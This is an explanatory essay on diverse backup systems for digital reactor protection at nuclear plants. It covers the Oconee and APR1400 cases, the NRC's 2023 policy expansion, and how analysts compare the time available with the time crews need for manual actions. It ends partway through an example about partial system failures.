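Canada's CANDU reactors each have two shutdown systems, and either can shut the reactor down in every design-basis event, so neither is really just a backup. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. At the Darlington plant, both systems run on computers, with different manufacturers, programming languages and development teams. The target is that each system be unavailable less than a thousandth of the time, and that both be unavailable at once less than a millionth of the time.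 The second figure is the first squared, so it holds only if the two systems fail independently.

National rules also differ on which accidents the backup has to cover. The automatic backups at Olkiluoto 3, Flamanville 3 and Sizewell B cover the more frequent events. An American assessment covers every event in the plant's safety analysis, including the sudden rupture of the largest coolant pipe. European regulators may still be stricter about the events they include. Some treat an accident combined with a failed protection system as part of the design basis, while the NRC treats it as beyond the design basis.

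### An accident too fast for operators

At Oconee, Duke's engineers assumed that the new digital system failed completely and checked the plant against sixteen transients and accidents. The plant met the criteria in all but the largest pipe break, although some events needed operator action.

The exception was the large-break loss-of-coolant accident. A break this large empties the reactor quickly, and low-pressure pumps must refill it. Without the automatic signal to start the pumps, the emergency coolant arrived too late. Jones noted that operators have longer to respond under realistic assumptions than under the usual pessimistic ones, but Duke's argument for this accident did not rely on operators starting the pumps. Operators at similar plants have little time to respond, and crews at Turkey Point had about four minutes.

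Duke did not want to add a diverse system to start the pumps. In March 2003 it asked the NRC to leave the accident out of the assessment, arguing that the software was very unlikely to fail at the same time as a large pipe and that the plant could detect leaks. Large pipes usually leak before they break, so operators who find a small leak can shut the plant down before the pipe breaks. The NRC had accepted this reasoning before. This approach still relies on operators, but they should have far more time to act on a leak than the few minutes they would have after a rupture.

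The argument does not cover a pipe that breaks without a detectable leak beforehand, and it relies on the software failure being unlikely, although nobody can measure how unlikely it is. It also did not apply to steam line breaks, because Oconee had no leak detection there, so Duke had to analyse those breaks. The plant met the criteria.

Duke put off design work on the diverse system and asked for an answer by June 2003, hoping to install the first digital system in the autumn of 2004. It did not apply for the licence amendment until January 2008, and the NRC granted it two years later. By then the design included diverse actuation for low-pressure injection after all, and also for high-pressure injection, Nuclear News reported. The amendment allowed Duke to replace 1970s solid-state controls, according to Nuclear Engineering International. With the automatic backup, the plant's safety after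 a large break no longer depended on leak detection or on how fast a crew could act.

### Designs that leave part of the work to people

Designers of a new reactor can divide the work between automatic systems and operators from the start. In Mitsubishi's US-APWR, the diverse actuation system automatically starts whatever the plant needs within the first ten minutes. Operators handle the rest from a separate panel in the control room with conventional switches, indicators and alarms. The company's coping analysis, which calculates how the plant would fare with its digital systems disabled, justifies relying on them. The ten-minute threshold is much less cautious than the 2007 criterion, but it still gives the crew time to find out what has happened before they have to act.

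The designers of the Korean APR1400 divided backup actions between operators and an automatic system by function. The automatic system trips the reactor and turbine and starts auxiliary feedwater, which cools the steam generators when the main feedwater supply is lost. It also starts safety injection, specifically to help with a large pipe break that coincides with a software failure. Duke had hoped to do without an automatic backup for safety injection.

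Other functions have only a manual backup. If the digital systems fail, operators use hardwired switches to close the main steam lines, isolate the containment and start the containment spray. The switches connect to the equipment below the level of the software that might have failed. Operators also have switches for auxiliary feedwater and safety injection, in case the automatic backup for those functions fails.

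According to the IAEA report, operators use these switches and a separate set of displays for all the manual actions that the APR1400's safety analysis credits. This division seems sensible because a large break leaves too little time for a person to start injection reliably, while the containment functions mainly limit the consequences and can probably wait longer. The division also keeps the automatic backup small, so there are fewer ways for it to actuate by mistake.

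### The argument over leaving out the backup

In 2022 the NRC staff sought to add a risk-informed option to the 1993 policy, so that an owner could leave out the diverse automatic system if the risk was low.

More than 100 people attended a public meeting on the plan in February. *Summary of the Public Comment Gathering Meeting* (Jain, 2022) records that participants asked how much risk from common-cause failures the NRC was already accepting and whether it would name a maximum. One participant complained that the staff had not explained how they would handle unlikely events with grave consequences. The risk thresholds in the staff's later guidance answer the question about a maximum, at least for the simplest form of the risk-informed route. They do not fully address the complaint, because a small increase in the frequency of core damage is little indication of how bad the damage would be.

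The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry on policy, wanted a broader change. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, Campbell (2022) argued for NEI that the old policy reflected the inexperience of the early 1990s. Engineers had since developed standards for safety software, and other industries had learned to use it in cars, aircraft and chemical plants. Campbell also argued that requiring a separate diverse system made upgrades expensive and complicated, so plants kept obsolete equipment for longer.

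As evidence of progress, Campbell reported that one utility had cut the reactor trips associated with its feedwater and turbine controls by between 74 and 95 percent after digital upgrades. These figures are impressive, but they concern equipment that runs all the time and whose faults show up as trips. A protection system goes years without a demand, so a latent defect in it can remain undetected for years.

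Campbell's better argument concerned mistakes in requirements. Research on events at nuclear plants had found such mistakes to be the leading contributor, and diversity may not help with them. If two teams build different systems from the same incorrect requirement, both systems will do the wrong thing and still pass their tests. Campbell proposed using modern hazard analysis, which searches systematically for ways a control action could become unsafe. In one set of trials, engineering teams applied it to designs with defects they did not know about, and found or dealt with the errors that a traditional diversity assessment had missed. The trials show that the method can find defects, but not how many it misses.

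A manual backup can also work despite an error in the requirements. An operator who sees the water level falling can start a pump even if a designer wrote the wrong condition into both automatic systems. NEI accordingly proposed wording that listed monitoring and manual action among the measures an owner could use in place of a diverse system.

The staff accepted part of this. Dorman wrote that digital design, guidance on using risk in decisions, and the checking of risk models had all matured enough to support a more flexible policy. But the staff would not accept numerical claims that better design had made a failure less likely, and they promised to inform the commissioners before approving any such claim.

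They also refused NEI's request to extend the approach to the independent manual controls, because without those controls operators could not shut the reactor down, cool it or isolate the containment if the digital system failed. An owner could still request an exemption for a particular plant.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that advises the commissioners, reviewed the proposal in November 2022. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (2022), the ACRS called the approach reasonable but was concerned about the wording on manual controls. In their 1993 text, the staff had described these controls in detail and said they should be hardwired. The commissioners at the time had kept this as general guidance to apply case by case, but the new proposal did not mention that guidance.

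The committee considered a manual backup that does not depend on software an important design principle. It listed ways software can fail that older equipment cannot, such as a processor locking up without any sign of trouble. The staff assured the committee that the old guidance still applied except where the new policy changed it, and the committee asked the commissioners to say so explicitly.

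The NRC commissioners approved the expansion in 2023, and the agency published their voting record, *VR-SECY-22-0076* (2023), on May 25. The marked-up text in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows that the commissioners let applicants combine best-estimate and risk-informed methods, whereas the staff had proposed letting them choose only one. The commissioners also allowed alternatives to the independent manual controls.

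NEI soon drafted a method for using the new freedom, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), in which an owner identifies the unsafe actions that a digital system could take, ranks them by risk and chooses protective measures to match. NEI also argued that a diverse system that contributes little to safety takes money and staff away from work that would contribute more. It pointed out that the average frequency of core damage at US plants fell by a factor of ten between 1992 and 2020, and credited risk-informed decisions. The figure is weak evidence about digital failures because most of the plants still had analog protection during those years, though risk-informed decisions may well have helped.

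Under the change, if an owner shows that a failure adds too little risk to need a diverse automatic system, operators may be the only backup left. They will normally have independent controls, but the owner does not have to show that they could use those controls in time unless the risk calculation includes their response.

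## Calculating the time available and the time required

An owner who wants to rely on operators has to show that the time available for an action is longer than the time required, and that operators can act correctly and reliably in the time available. NRC reviewers judge this comparison using *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the agency's standard review plan. The owner needs this analysis however much time is available, because too many other conditions can affect whether an action succeeds.

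### The time available

The time available runs from the start of the event to the moment by which operators must have finished their actions. The analyst finds it by calculating how temperatures, pressures and water levels change without the failed functions, up to the point where the plant would exceed one of the dose or barrier limits for that event. Each combination of event and failure has its own time available.

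Suppose that a pressurized-water reactor loses its main feedwater. The reactor trips, but a software failure keeps the auxiliary feedwater from starting. The steam generators can lose 78 tonnes of water before the plant exceeds a limit, and the water boils away at 3 tonnes a minute, so the plant reaches the limit after 26 minutes.

Operators have to finish earlier than that, because pumps take time to reach full speed and water takes time to arrive. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984), describes a draft industry standard called N660, under which the designer subtracted equipment and process delays from the time at which the plant would reach its limit. If those delays add up to two minutes in the feedwater example, operators have 24 minutes. The subtraction is only a first approximation, since conditions can keep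 getting worse for a while after the pumps start. The analyst can check it by rerunning the calculation with the action at 24 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 10 percent less water at the start and 20 percent more heat, the steam generators last 19.5 minutes, and operators have 17.5 minutes to act. NRC reviewers accept either realistic or conservative assumptions for a common-cause failure, according to Branch Technical Position 7-19. A realistic calculation has little or none of the allowance for error built into a conservative one, so the owner has to provide it separately, as a time margin.

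### When each clock starts

The industry white paper that the NRC released with its staff's comments in 2008 covered only the time required. Specialists in control systems and human factors wrote it and left the plant calculation to others. This division of labour is natural, but the two groups of engineers can easily start counting time from different moments.

NRC reviewers had already complained that several of the times given in the white paper had no stated starting point. One reviewer also asked whether a figure was the minimum time an operator must have or the maximum an operator could take. Twenty-five minutes would satisfy a 15-minute minimum for the time available but exceed a 15-minute maximum for the time taken. The paper was clearer about the dilution of boron, a neutron absorber in the coolant, while a reactor is shut down. It said that if operators are to deal with this event,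 they should have 15 minutes between the alarm and the loss of shutdown margin.

An analysis avoids such confusion by giving each interval a start and an end.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the first cue | The event begins | The crew gets the first alarm or reading that calls for action |
| Diagnosis and decision | The first cue appears | An operator begins the first step of the action |
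| Execution | An operator begins the first step | An operator completes the last step |
| Equipment delay | An operator completes the last step | The equipment is doing its job |

The equipment delay belongs to the plant calculation, which has already subtracted it. The other three intervals make up the time required:

time required = delay to the first cue + diagnosis and decision + execution

The action passes if there is also room for the margin:

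time required + time margin < time available

Some engineers measure the available time from the cue instead. *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies* (Loesch, Sallade and Robertson, 2022) does this for manual actions that keep a function available during maintenance. It requires Tcog + Texe to be less than Tsw − Tdelay, where Tcog is the time for thinking, Texe the time for carrying out the action, Tsw the whole window and Tdelay the wait for the cue. This is the same test with the delay moved to the other side of the inequality. But an analyst who measures the available time from the start of the event and the crew's time from the cue leaves out the delay and credits the crew with time it does not have.

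The delay before the first alarm can be hard to estimate when the digital system has failed, because that alarm may normally come from the failed system. The white paper suggested an alarm on separate equipment to alert the crew when the diverse actuation system had acted. Designers would delay this alarm so that it would not sound when the main protection system worked normally, but the wait would use up some of the time the crew has to act.

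According to the white paper, realistic assumptions do not change the delay to the first cue. That seems doubtful where the cue is an alarm triggered by a changing condition such as water level. If the water falls more slowly than in a pessimistic calculation, the low-level alarm also sounds later. An analyst who combines the later time limit from a realistic calculation with the earlier alarm from a pessimistic one will overestimate the time the crew has to act.

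### One minute for each manipulation

Estimates of a crew's time usually start from ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). According to the white paper, the standard divides the response into indication, diagnosis and manipulation, which correspond to the first three rows of the table. It allows at least one minute for each "discrete manipulation", such as starting a pump. If the plant needs a credited action within 30 minutes, the standard also calls for operators to be able to perform it from the control room.

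The idea is older than the current standard. The N660 draft allowed more time for rarer and more severe accidents because operators would be under more stress and less familiar with the procedures. Earlier Oak Ridge researchers, whom Kozinsky and colleagues quote, found four phases implicit in the draft. The first, which they called "shock", was a period in which operators take no positive action. Then came diagnosis, an immediate action, and further actions under less stress. The thinking part of the response also included checking whether the automatic systems had worked, and a crew would probably discover a failed protection system during that check.

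The one-minute rule depends on what counts as a manipulation. The white paper found the standard unclear on this and proposed counting steps as one manipulation if they belonged together and their controls were grouped together. Opening two valves and starting a pump would take one minute if all three controls were on the same touch screen or a well-defined section of a panel, but three minutes if the operator had to move between screens or panel sections. Reading a group of instruments would also count as one manipulation if they were on a single display that clearly marked abnormal values.

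Counting a group of controls as one control gives designers a reason to put related controls together, which probably helps operators. But an owner can also cut the calculated time by two-thirds by drawing a boundary around three controls, whether or not operators become three times as fast. Under the method, the owner should document a justification for each grouping. An NRC reviewer asked what would happen if operating experience showed that a longer time was more realistic.

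Industry also wanted to use the standard for a purpose it was not written for. According to the introduction to an earlier edition, partly reproduced in GlobalSpec's catalogue of engineering standards, the intervals were minimum values that a plant's design had to provide before its safety analysis could rely on an operator. They were not meant as a basis for the actual times in procedures or training. The white paper shortened diagnosis and grouped manipulations to turn these design allowances into realistic predictions, but making a design rule less pessimistic does not by itself make it an accurate forecast of what people will do.

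The NRC staff accept the standard's way of breaking a task into parts, but in their 2016 guidance they warn that its time intervals were validated on analog controls and may not be accurate for credited actions in general. On an analog panel, an operator walks to a switch and turns it. On a digital workstation, the operator may have to find the right screen, select a component and confirm the command, but could also be saved a walk across the room. The standard's intervals could therefore be too short or too long for digital controls.

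In 2019, ANS replaced the 1994 edition of the standard, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, with *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*. The new title omits the word "design", and the scope now includes methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the times for manual actions. The standard now looks more like a programme for managing operator actions throughout a plant's life than a set of minimum intervals for designers. ANS reaffirmed the 2019 edition in October 2024, according to its list of standards projects, the *LLWRCC Org Chart*.

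The NRC issued its warning before the 2019 revision and cited the old title, so it was not judging the new edition. But the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* lists the December 2016 chapter as the latest version. An owner who uses the 2019 edition would therefore be wise to show that its times suit the controls in question.

### Other ways to estimate the crew's time

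The owner must base the estimate on a written sequence of actions, whatever method is used. The sequence can come from the emergency operating procedures for an existing plant, or from the vendor's guidelines or a task analysis for a design without finished procedures. A task analysis lists what operators have to notice, decide and do. The owner estimates a time for each part of the sequence, such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure, checking that a valve is open and starting a pump. The estimate must also account for communication, travel, workload and time pressure.

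Some of the conditions keep the owner from assuming an unusually well-staffed or well-equipped control room:

- The crew is no larger than the minimum in the plant's operating licence. If the action needs more people, the estimate includes the time to call them in.
- Operators use only the alarms, displays, controls and equipment that would still work during the event.
- There is enough time to go through every procedure that applies, whether the crew uses one, several in turn or several at once.

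Besides ANSI/ANS-58.8, the NRC staff accept interviews and surveys of operators, reviews of operating experience, expert panels, mock-ups of the controls and computer models of human behaviour. They warn that methods based on expert judgement can be biased and that the uncertainty in the results is hard to quantify. The staff therefore want owners to question experts in a structured way that reduces bias and makes the uncertainty explicit. They cite, among other examples, a method for assessing earthquake hazards, where analysts also have to rely on experts because data are scarce. For expert panels on operator actions, they cite *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007), which deals with fires.

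Experienced operators know how long it takes to start a pump because they have done it many times. Few, if any, have had to recognize an accident while a software defect was blocking the protection system. An expert panel is therefore likely to estimate execution time more reliably than diagnosis time, and its members may all underestimate how long diagnosis would take.

Records of real events avoid some of this bias, but the event has to resemble the one in the analysis. The NRC staff ask the owner to explain the similarities and differences. For example, a record of a crew starting auxiliary feedwater in three minutes with all its alarms working would help show how long the controls take to operate, but it would be little help in predicting how the crew would respond to misleading displays.

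Computer models can add up the time each step takes and show how much the total varies. Kozinsky and colleagues built one with modules for detecting a disturbance, processing information, operating equipment and recovering from errors. It produced a range of completion times with a probability for each. For a relief-valve failure at a boiling-water reactor, the predictions generally agreed with times from operating plants, though the developers wanted more extensive tests. The model left out how people interpret unfamiliar situations, which was beyond the project's scope. The developers assumed that operators would mostly follow rules and practised skills, so the model would probably be least accurate in an accident that did not fit the rules.

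Researchers are still collecting basic data on how long people take to perform tasks. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* compares students with professional operators and tests which of 13 statistical distributions fit their times for elementary tasks. Such data could replace the flat one-minute allowance with a realistic range of times. They would help less with estimating diagnosis time, which depends on the accident as well as on how quickly operators perform each elementary task.

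### The 2008 dispute over diagnosis

The white paper's most important proposal was to allow almost no time for diagnosis. It argued that the standard's allowance suited the pessimistic analysis of ordinary accidents but was too long for a realistic analysis. If at least two separate alarms sounded, operators would not need to wonder whether one was false and could go straight to the emergency operating procedures.

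The paper described two ways for the crew to proceed from there. If the software failure left the displays mostly intact, operators would follow the usual procedures for the accident. As at Turkey Point, those procedures would lead them to do by hand whatever the protection system had failed to do, even without an alarm for the software failure.

If the failure damaged the displays, an alarm unique to that failure would send the crew to a different set of procedures. These focus on a few critical safety functions and need only a small set of instruments. Operators would learn a single response to the alarm, which is to open those procedures. The white paper concluded that diagnosis would then take no more than one minute, the time for a manipulation.

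There was a reasonable argument for this. Older procedures required operators to identify the accident and then find the matching instructions. By the early 1980s the industry was introducing procedures based on symptoms, such as falling pressure or rising temperature. Kozinsky and colleagues explained that, under these procedures, diagnosis ends once the crew has confirmed the disturbance and classified its symptoms. Loesch and colleagues likewise do not count following an alarm's procedure or working through a series of if-then steps as diagnosis.

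But operators following such procedures still have to interpret the symptoms correctly. NRC reviewers objected that a common-cause failure during an accident would set off a cascade of alarms, delaying detection and diagnosis. Two distinct alarms that may be convincing on their own are easier to miss among dozens.

Another reviewer pointed out that the white paper assumed failed displays would fail completely. Crews can see that a blank screen is unusable, but a partly working one may show a mixture of correct and false readings. The staff also wanted extra time allowed for crews to recognize the failure and for the possible loss of on-screen procedures. If the same defect disabled those procedures, the crew would have to find paper copies before it could follow the first step.

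The staff's objections seem stronger than the industry's case, although neither side supported its position with measured times. The white paper described a crew that knows which procedure to use and trusts what it sees. That may be fair for a complete failure with a clear, independent alarm, but it is much less convincing for partial failures, which the NRC staff still warn may take longer to evaluate than total ones. The staff said only that diagnosis would be "delayed somewhat", without giving a number an analyst could use.

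The NRC staff settled the matter in November 2008 with *DI&C-ISG-05* (2008), which adopted the industry's basic comparison of time available and time required, along with realistic assumptions about the plant. An owner could use the method to justify actions needed within 30 minutes, which the 2007 criterion had ruled out unless the staff accepted another approach. But the owner had to estimate a time for each part of the response, "including cognitive tasks such as diagnosis", and could rely only on alarms, controls and displays that would survive the failure. The staff did not adopt the one-minute rule for diagnosis, although an owner could still argue for one minute if it gave the basis for that time.

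The guidance became an appendix to the review plan in 2014. In its notice that year, the NRC reported 12 comments on the draft from one industry stakeholder and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Some were requests for more guidance on uncertainty in both the time available and the time required. The 2016 chapter replaced the appendix and extended the method beyond digital failures to other credited manual actions.

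### How much margin is enough

If a crew's estimated time equals the time available, the crew would finish late in about half of cases, assuming the estimate is accurate and the crew is as likely to be slower than estimated as it is to be faster. The owner therefore has to leave a margin. The NRC staff do not fix its size, but one method they accept is to set it equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error.

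An error is credible if operating experience and a human reliability analysis (a study of how, and how often, people make mistakes in a task) suggest that it could plausibly happen. The error may be an omitted step or a wrong action. The analyst works out how long the crew would take to notice each error, undo its effects and perform the correct step. Event trees, which branch wherever a person may succeed or fail, can help identify the errors and the ways to recover from them.

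In the feedwater example, an operator might forget to open a valve, discover this two minutes later at the next flow check, and take another minute to open it. Or the operator might start the wrong pump, notice after two minutes, and need two more to stop it and start the right one. Recovery takes three minutes in the first case and four in the second. The margin is the longer time, four minutes, rather than the sum, because the rule allows for only one error.

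This rule usefully ties the margin to something that could go wrong, but it does not cover a second crew error or a plant calculation that is a few minutes out. The 2008 guidance based the margin mainly on recovery from error. The 2016 version also requires the margin to account for uncertainty in the analysis, so an owner with an uncertain estimate may need a margin longer than the recovery time.

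Misdiagnosis can also be a credible error. A crew that enters the wrong procedure may take much longer to notice its mistake than one that starts the wrong pump, because each step of the wrong procedure can seem reasonable. An analyst who considers only errors at the controls may therefore choose too small a margin.

The NRC staff look more closely at complex situations and at actions with limited margin, for example when the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes in the 2007 criterion instead ran until the plant needed the failed function, so an action that met that criterion may now need closer review.

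If the time available is less than 30 minutes, the gap between it and the time required must also be less than 30 minutes, however fast the crew is. Actions that the old criterion would have excluded therefore still get special attention, but the owner can now try to justify them.

### A worked example

The feedwater accident is a complete example, with illustrative figures. The time available is 24 minutes. The first alarm comes after one minute, the crew takes five minutes to find out that auxiliary feedwater has not started and decide what to do, and starting it by hand takes six manipulations of one minute each. Recovering from a single error takes at most four minutes.

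The table compares this base case with two others. In one, the owner uses the one-minute diagnosis from the white paper. In the other, misleading indications suggest that auxiliary feedwater is running, and the crew needs ten more minutes to discover that it is not.

| Minutes | Base case | One-minute diagnosis | Misleading indications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the first cue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and decision | 5 | 1 | 15 |
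| Six manipulations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Time required** | **12** | **8** | **22** |
| Recovery from one error | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** | **12** | **26** |
| Time available | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

All three cases have the same plant, controls and procedure, and only the diagnosis time changes. With misleading indications, the crew would finish in 22 minutes without mistakes, two minutes before the deadline. The action fails the assessment because a single error that delayed the crew by four minutes would make it miss the deadline.

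The time operators need to deal with misleading indications belongs in the time required, because the software failure causes those indications and the operators have not yet made a mistake when they see them. The margin still has to allow for an operator error. If an owner wrongly counted the misleading indications as the single error, the margin would be ten minutes instead of four, and the total would be 12 plus 10, or 22 minutes, which passes.

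Errors in the other estimates matter less here. If every manipulation took two minutes, the base case would total 22 minutes and still pass. The base case would also pass, with a minute and a half left, if the time available were the 17.5 minutes given by the pessimistic plant calculation. An analyst can also check manipulation times fairly directly by having someone operate the controls or a mock-up. Diagnosis time depends on what the displays show and what the crew believes, and it can double or triple even when operators have to move the same equipment.

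For this action, diagnosis can take just under 13 minutes before the total time reaches the limit. The owner therefore has to show that crews would recognize the problem within that time, rather than in exactly five minutes, even when some of their displays are wrong.

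## Displays and controls that still work after the failure

A software defect that disables the automatic system may also affect the operator's display if both run the same program. To start a pump that the automatic system has failed to start, the crew needs a true reading from the plant and a switch that works. An operator is therefore a diverse means only if the signals and switches are diverse too, and the owner has to check this along the whole path from the sensor to the pump.

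### From the sensor to the pump

Suppose again that a plant has lost its main feedwater and a software failure keeps the auxiliary feedwater from starting. The crew has to see that the water level in the steam generators is falling, notice that no auxiliary feedwater is arriving, and start the pump. The table shows where along the signal paths the failed software could interfere.

| Part of the path | How failed software could interfere | One way to avoid it |
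|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | A sensor with its own processor may contain the defect | Use an analog sensor |
| Signal processing | The protection computer may alter the reading before the display receives it | Take the signal off before it reaches the computer |
| Display and alarm | The screen may freeze or show a false value, and the alarm may stay silent | Use a separate meter or a different type of computer |
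| Operator | A false reading may persuade the operator that all is well | Provide a second reading for comparison |
| Switch | An on-screen command may have to cross the failed network | Give the switch its own wiring |
| Command logic | A failed controller may ignore or overrule the command | Connect the switch below the controller |
| Pump | The signal that reports whether the pump is running may pass back through the failed software | Measure the flow of water directly |

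The last row matters because operators need to know whether their action worked, even when nothing has failed. At one plant, an operator tried to open a feedwater valve with a series of short key presses, unaware that each press changed the demand by only about 0.1 percent. The valve barely moved, and the reactor tripped on low steam generator level.

The automatic system and its backup can safely share some equipment. Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020), commenting on a draft of the NRC staff's guidance, argued that one piece of analog equipment could serve both because it cannot contain a digital design defect. In its view, the backup had to be unaffected by the defect but did not need to be electrically separate. The staff's 2024 wording is similar, explaining "independent and diverse" as unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure. However, if a shared sensor breaks, both the crew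 and the automatic system get the wrong reading.

Sharing the priority module, which receives commands from both the main system and the backup, is more dangerous. The 2020 draft gave the main system priority whenever it was operable and available. Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that a system with a hidden defect can appear operable, so it could keep blocking the backup. The firm wanted the module to carry out whichever command would put the equipment in its safe state.

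Under current NRC guidance, safety and protection functions come first, and reviewers should check for components with more than one safe state. For example, a valve that feeds a steam generator should be open if the generator is needed for cooling, but closed if that generator's steam line has broken. A module that always gave priority to "open" would put the valve in the wrong position in the second case.

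### What the rules require

The fourth point of US policy calls for independent displays and controls in the main control room. In 1993 the NRC staff wanted these to be hardwired and safety grade, meaning built to the strict standards for nuclear safety equipment. According to the NRC memorandum recording the decision, the commissioners removed the safety-grade requirement and kept the detailed instructions, including the one about hardwiring, only as general guidance.

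The commissioners reasoned that the third point already let equipment outside the safety class back up a safety function, and that the functions in the fourth point were a subset of those. The memorandum is easy to misread because its numbered text still says "safety grade" and only the explanation underneath removes it. The National Research Council also recorded that, under the early policy, the staff did not require the fourth point at existing plants. The 2023 version contains no such exemption.

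Under the current staff guidance, the displays and controls are acceptable if they meet these criteria:

- The owner identifies a minimum inventory with which operators can start the critical safety functions and monitor the conditions that support them. For today's light-water reactors, typical functions are controlling reactivity, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, isolating the containment and keeping it intact.
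- The controls are in the main control room and start a whole system or division. If the plant's licence lets one division stay out of service continuously, they must work on at least one that is in service.
- The common-cause failure is unlikely to affect the displays and controls.
- Any equipment outside the safety class is good and reliable enough for the conditions of the event.
- Approved procedures prescribe the actions, and operators train for them.
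- A human factors evaluation shows that the actions are feasible and reliable.

An owner who proposes a different approach will generally still have to meet the last four. The owner can mainly choose where the controls are and how much of the plant each one operates.

The displays and controls do not have to be hardwired or safety grade to satisfy the fourth point. But the policy does not override the older engineering standards that many plants must follow, which require some manual controls to match the quality of the protection system. An owner could presumably use one set of switches for both purposes if they met the stricter standard and the defect could not affect them.

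Those safety-grade manual controls are the main subject of Regulatory Guide 1.62. The NRC's original 1973 version explains how to meet a requirement that operators can manually start each protective action at the system level despite any single failure. Digital systems made the guide out of date. The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision, adds that the manual controls should connect to the safety equipment downstream of the digital system's outputs. Manual and automatic initiation should share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final actuation devices and the pumps and valves. The displays should be unambiguous and visible from the controls.

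The draft also says that one manual command should do everything the automatic signal does, including starting supporting systems and putting actions in the right order. This saves the operator time, but it makes the command depend on the equipment that does the sequencing. At a plant with Turkey Point's defect, a manual command sent through the sequencer could have been blocked like the automatic one, while a switch wired to the pump's own starter would have avoided the block. The draft therefore calls for individual controls for each pump and valve as well.

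The draft accepts simple, dedicated software on diverse equipment, as well as relays, for sequencing a manual command, and notes that the staff's guidance at the time also accepted such software. It did not cover diverse manual controls outside the safety class. The NRC (2010) announced the finished revision that June and now describes the guide as also covering manual initiation as a method diverse from automatic initiation.

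### A backup set in one design

ABB Combustion Engineering's *CMF Evaluation for Limiting Fault Events* (1993) describes a minimum set of displays and controls for System 80+, a pressurized-water reactor with a computer-based control room. The company wrote it in response to a draft of the commissioners' policy, four months before they settled the policy.

The set has 18 continuously displayed readings and a small group of hardwired switches. The table groups them by purpose.

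| Purpose | Readings | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the chain reaction | Neutron power | None in this group; the analysis relies on a separate manual trip |
| Keeping coolant in the reactor | Coolant pressure, pressurizer level, coolant level in the reactor vessel, margin to boiling | Safety injection; isolation of the letdown line, which carries coolant out for treatment |
| Removing heat | Hot, cold and core-exit coolant temperatures; steam generator pressure and level; emergency feedwater tank level | Emergency feedwater; main steam isolation valves |
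| Protecting the containment | Pressure on two ranges, hydrogen, radiation, isolation valve position, water level in the reactor cavity | Containment spray; air purge valves |
| Detecting fuel damage | Radiation in the coolant | None |

A computer calculates three of the 18 readings: the core-exit temperatures, the vessel level and the margin to boiling. The company nevertheless judged that a failure of the protection software would not affect any of the 18.

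The plant's data processing system, which runs on diverse equipment and software, would give operators a third source of information besides this display and the one the company assumed had failed. It compares its own value for each key reading with the value on the display that might share the defect, and sounds an alarm if they disagree. Operators can then use the 18 readings to decide which value to believe.

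This is a good defence against faulty display software, but not against a faulty sensor. The data processing system gets these readings through isolated connections to the safety channels, so all the displays could show the same wrong number. Core power is an exception, because the system also receives signals from separate neutron sensors.

ABB Combustion Engineering used the set of displays and controls to deal with nine accidents that the plant's other diverse equipment had not been shown to handle under the usual criteria. It relaxed the criteria and, where necessary, relied on operators. It allowed one minute for each step in the emergency guidelines, which gave five minutes for a manual reactor trip and 15 minutes to close the main steam valves after a steam line broke outside the containment. After a feedwater line break, operators would start the containment spray at 16 minutes. These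 times are estimates, and they assume that operators would have clear alarms and validated readings.

The estimate for a broken letdown line includes time for operators to try the usual control before the backup. They realize within ten minutes that they must isolate the leak, find that the usual control has failed, and use the hardwired switch by 15 minutes. They have no reason to start with the backup unless they know that the usual control has failed.

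### Actions that operators were going to take anyway

Safety analyses have always relied on operators for some tasks in ordinary accidents. When a tube breaks inside a steam generator, for example, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam system, and operators normally have to identify and isolate the damaged generator. A fault in an older plant's automatic protection might not affect the displays and switches for this task.

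Nuclear Automation Engineering warned in its 2020 comments that in a modern, highly integrated system, one design defect could disable the controls for operator actions already in the safety analysis, so those actions would need diverse equipment too. An analyst who considers only which failed automatic functions operators could take over would miss this problem.

The System 80+ analysis shows that designers faced this problem in 1993. ABB Combustion Engineering assumed that, if a steam generator tube broke, the normal command to close the main steam valves would not work. Operators would have to notice the failure and use the hardwired switches. The company concluded that the delay should not push the radioactive release above the limits in the ordinary accident analysis.

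The NRC staff's 2024 guidance covers this only briefly. If a common-cause failure could disable a manual function that the accident analysis relies on, the applicant has to show that any other function meant to compensate is good enough.

### When only part of the system starts

The NRC staff warn that a crew may take longer to discover a partial failure than a total one. For example, one division of emergency cooling might start while the displays falsely show that the whole system has started. The crew would check the pumps when its procedure called for it, see that they all appeared to be running, and move on.

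The first, indirect sign of trouble is that the water level keeps falling although the cooling is supposedly at full strength. The leak may be larger than the pumps can handle, the level sensor may be wrong, or a pump may not be delivering water. Each calls for a different response, and the display that operators would normally use to tell them apart points to one of the first two.

Partial cooling also slows the accident, which gives the crew more time, though perhaps not enough. Suppose a reactor loses 5 tonnes of water a minute through a leak, each of two divisions can inject 3 tonnes a minute, and the plant reaches its limit after a net loss of 40 tonnes.

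| | Nothing starts, and displays are correct | One division starts, and displays report two |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss of water per minute | 5 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Time available | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time until the crew notices a problem | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Time to find the cause | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Time to start the missing pumps | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| **Time required** | **6 minutes** | **21 minutes** |

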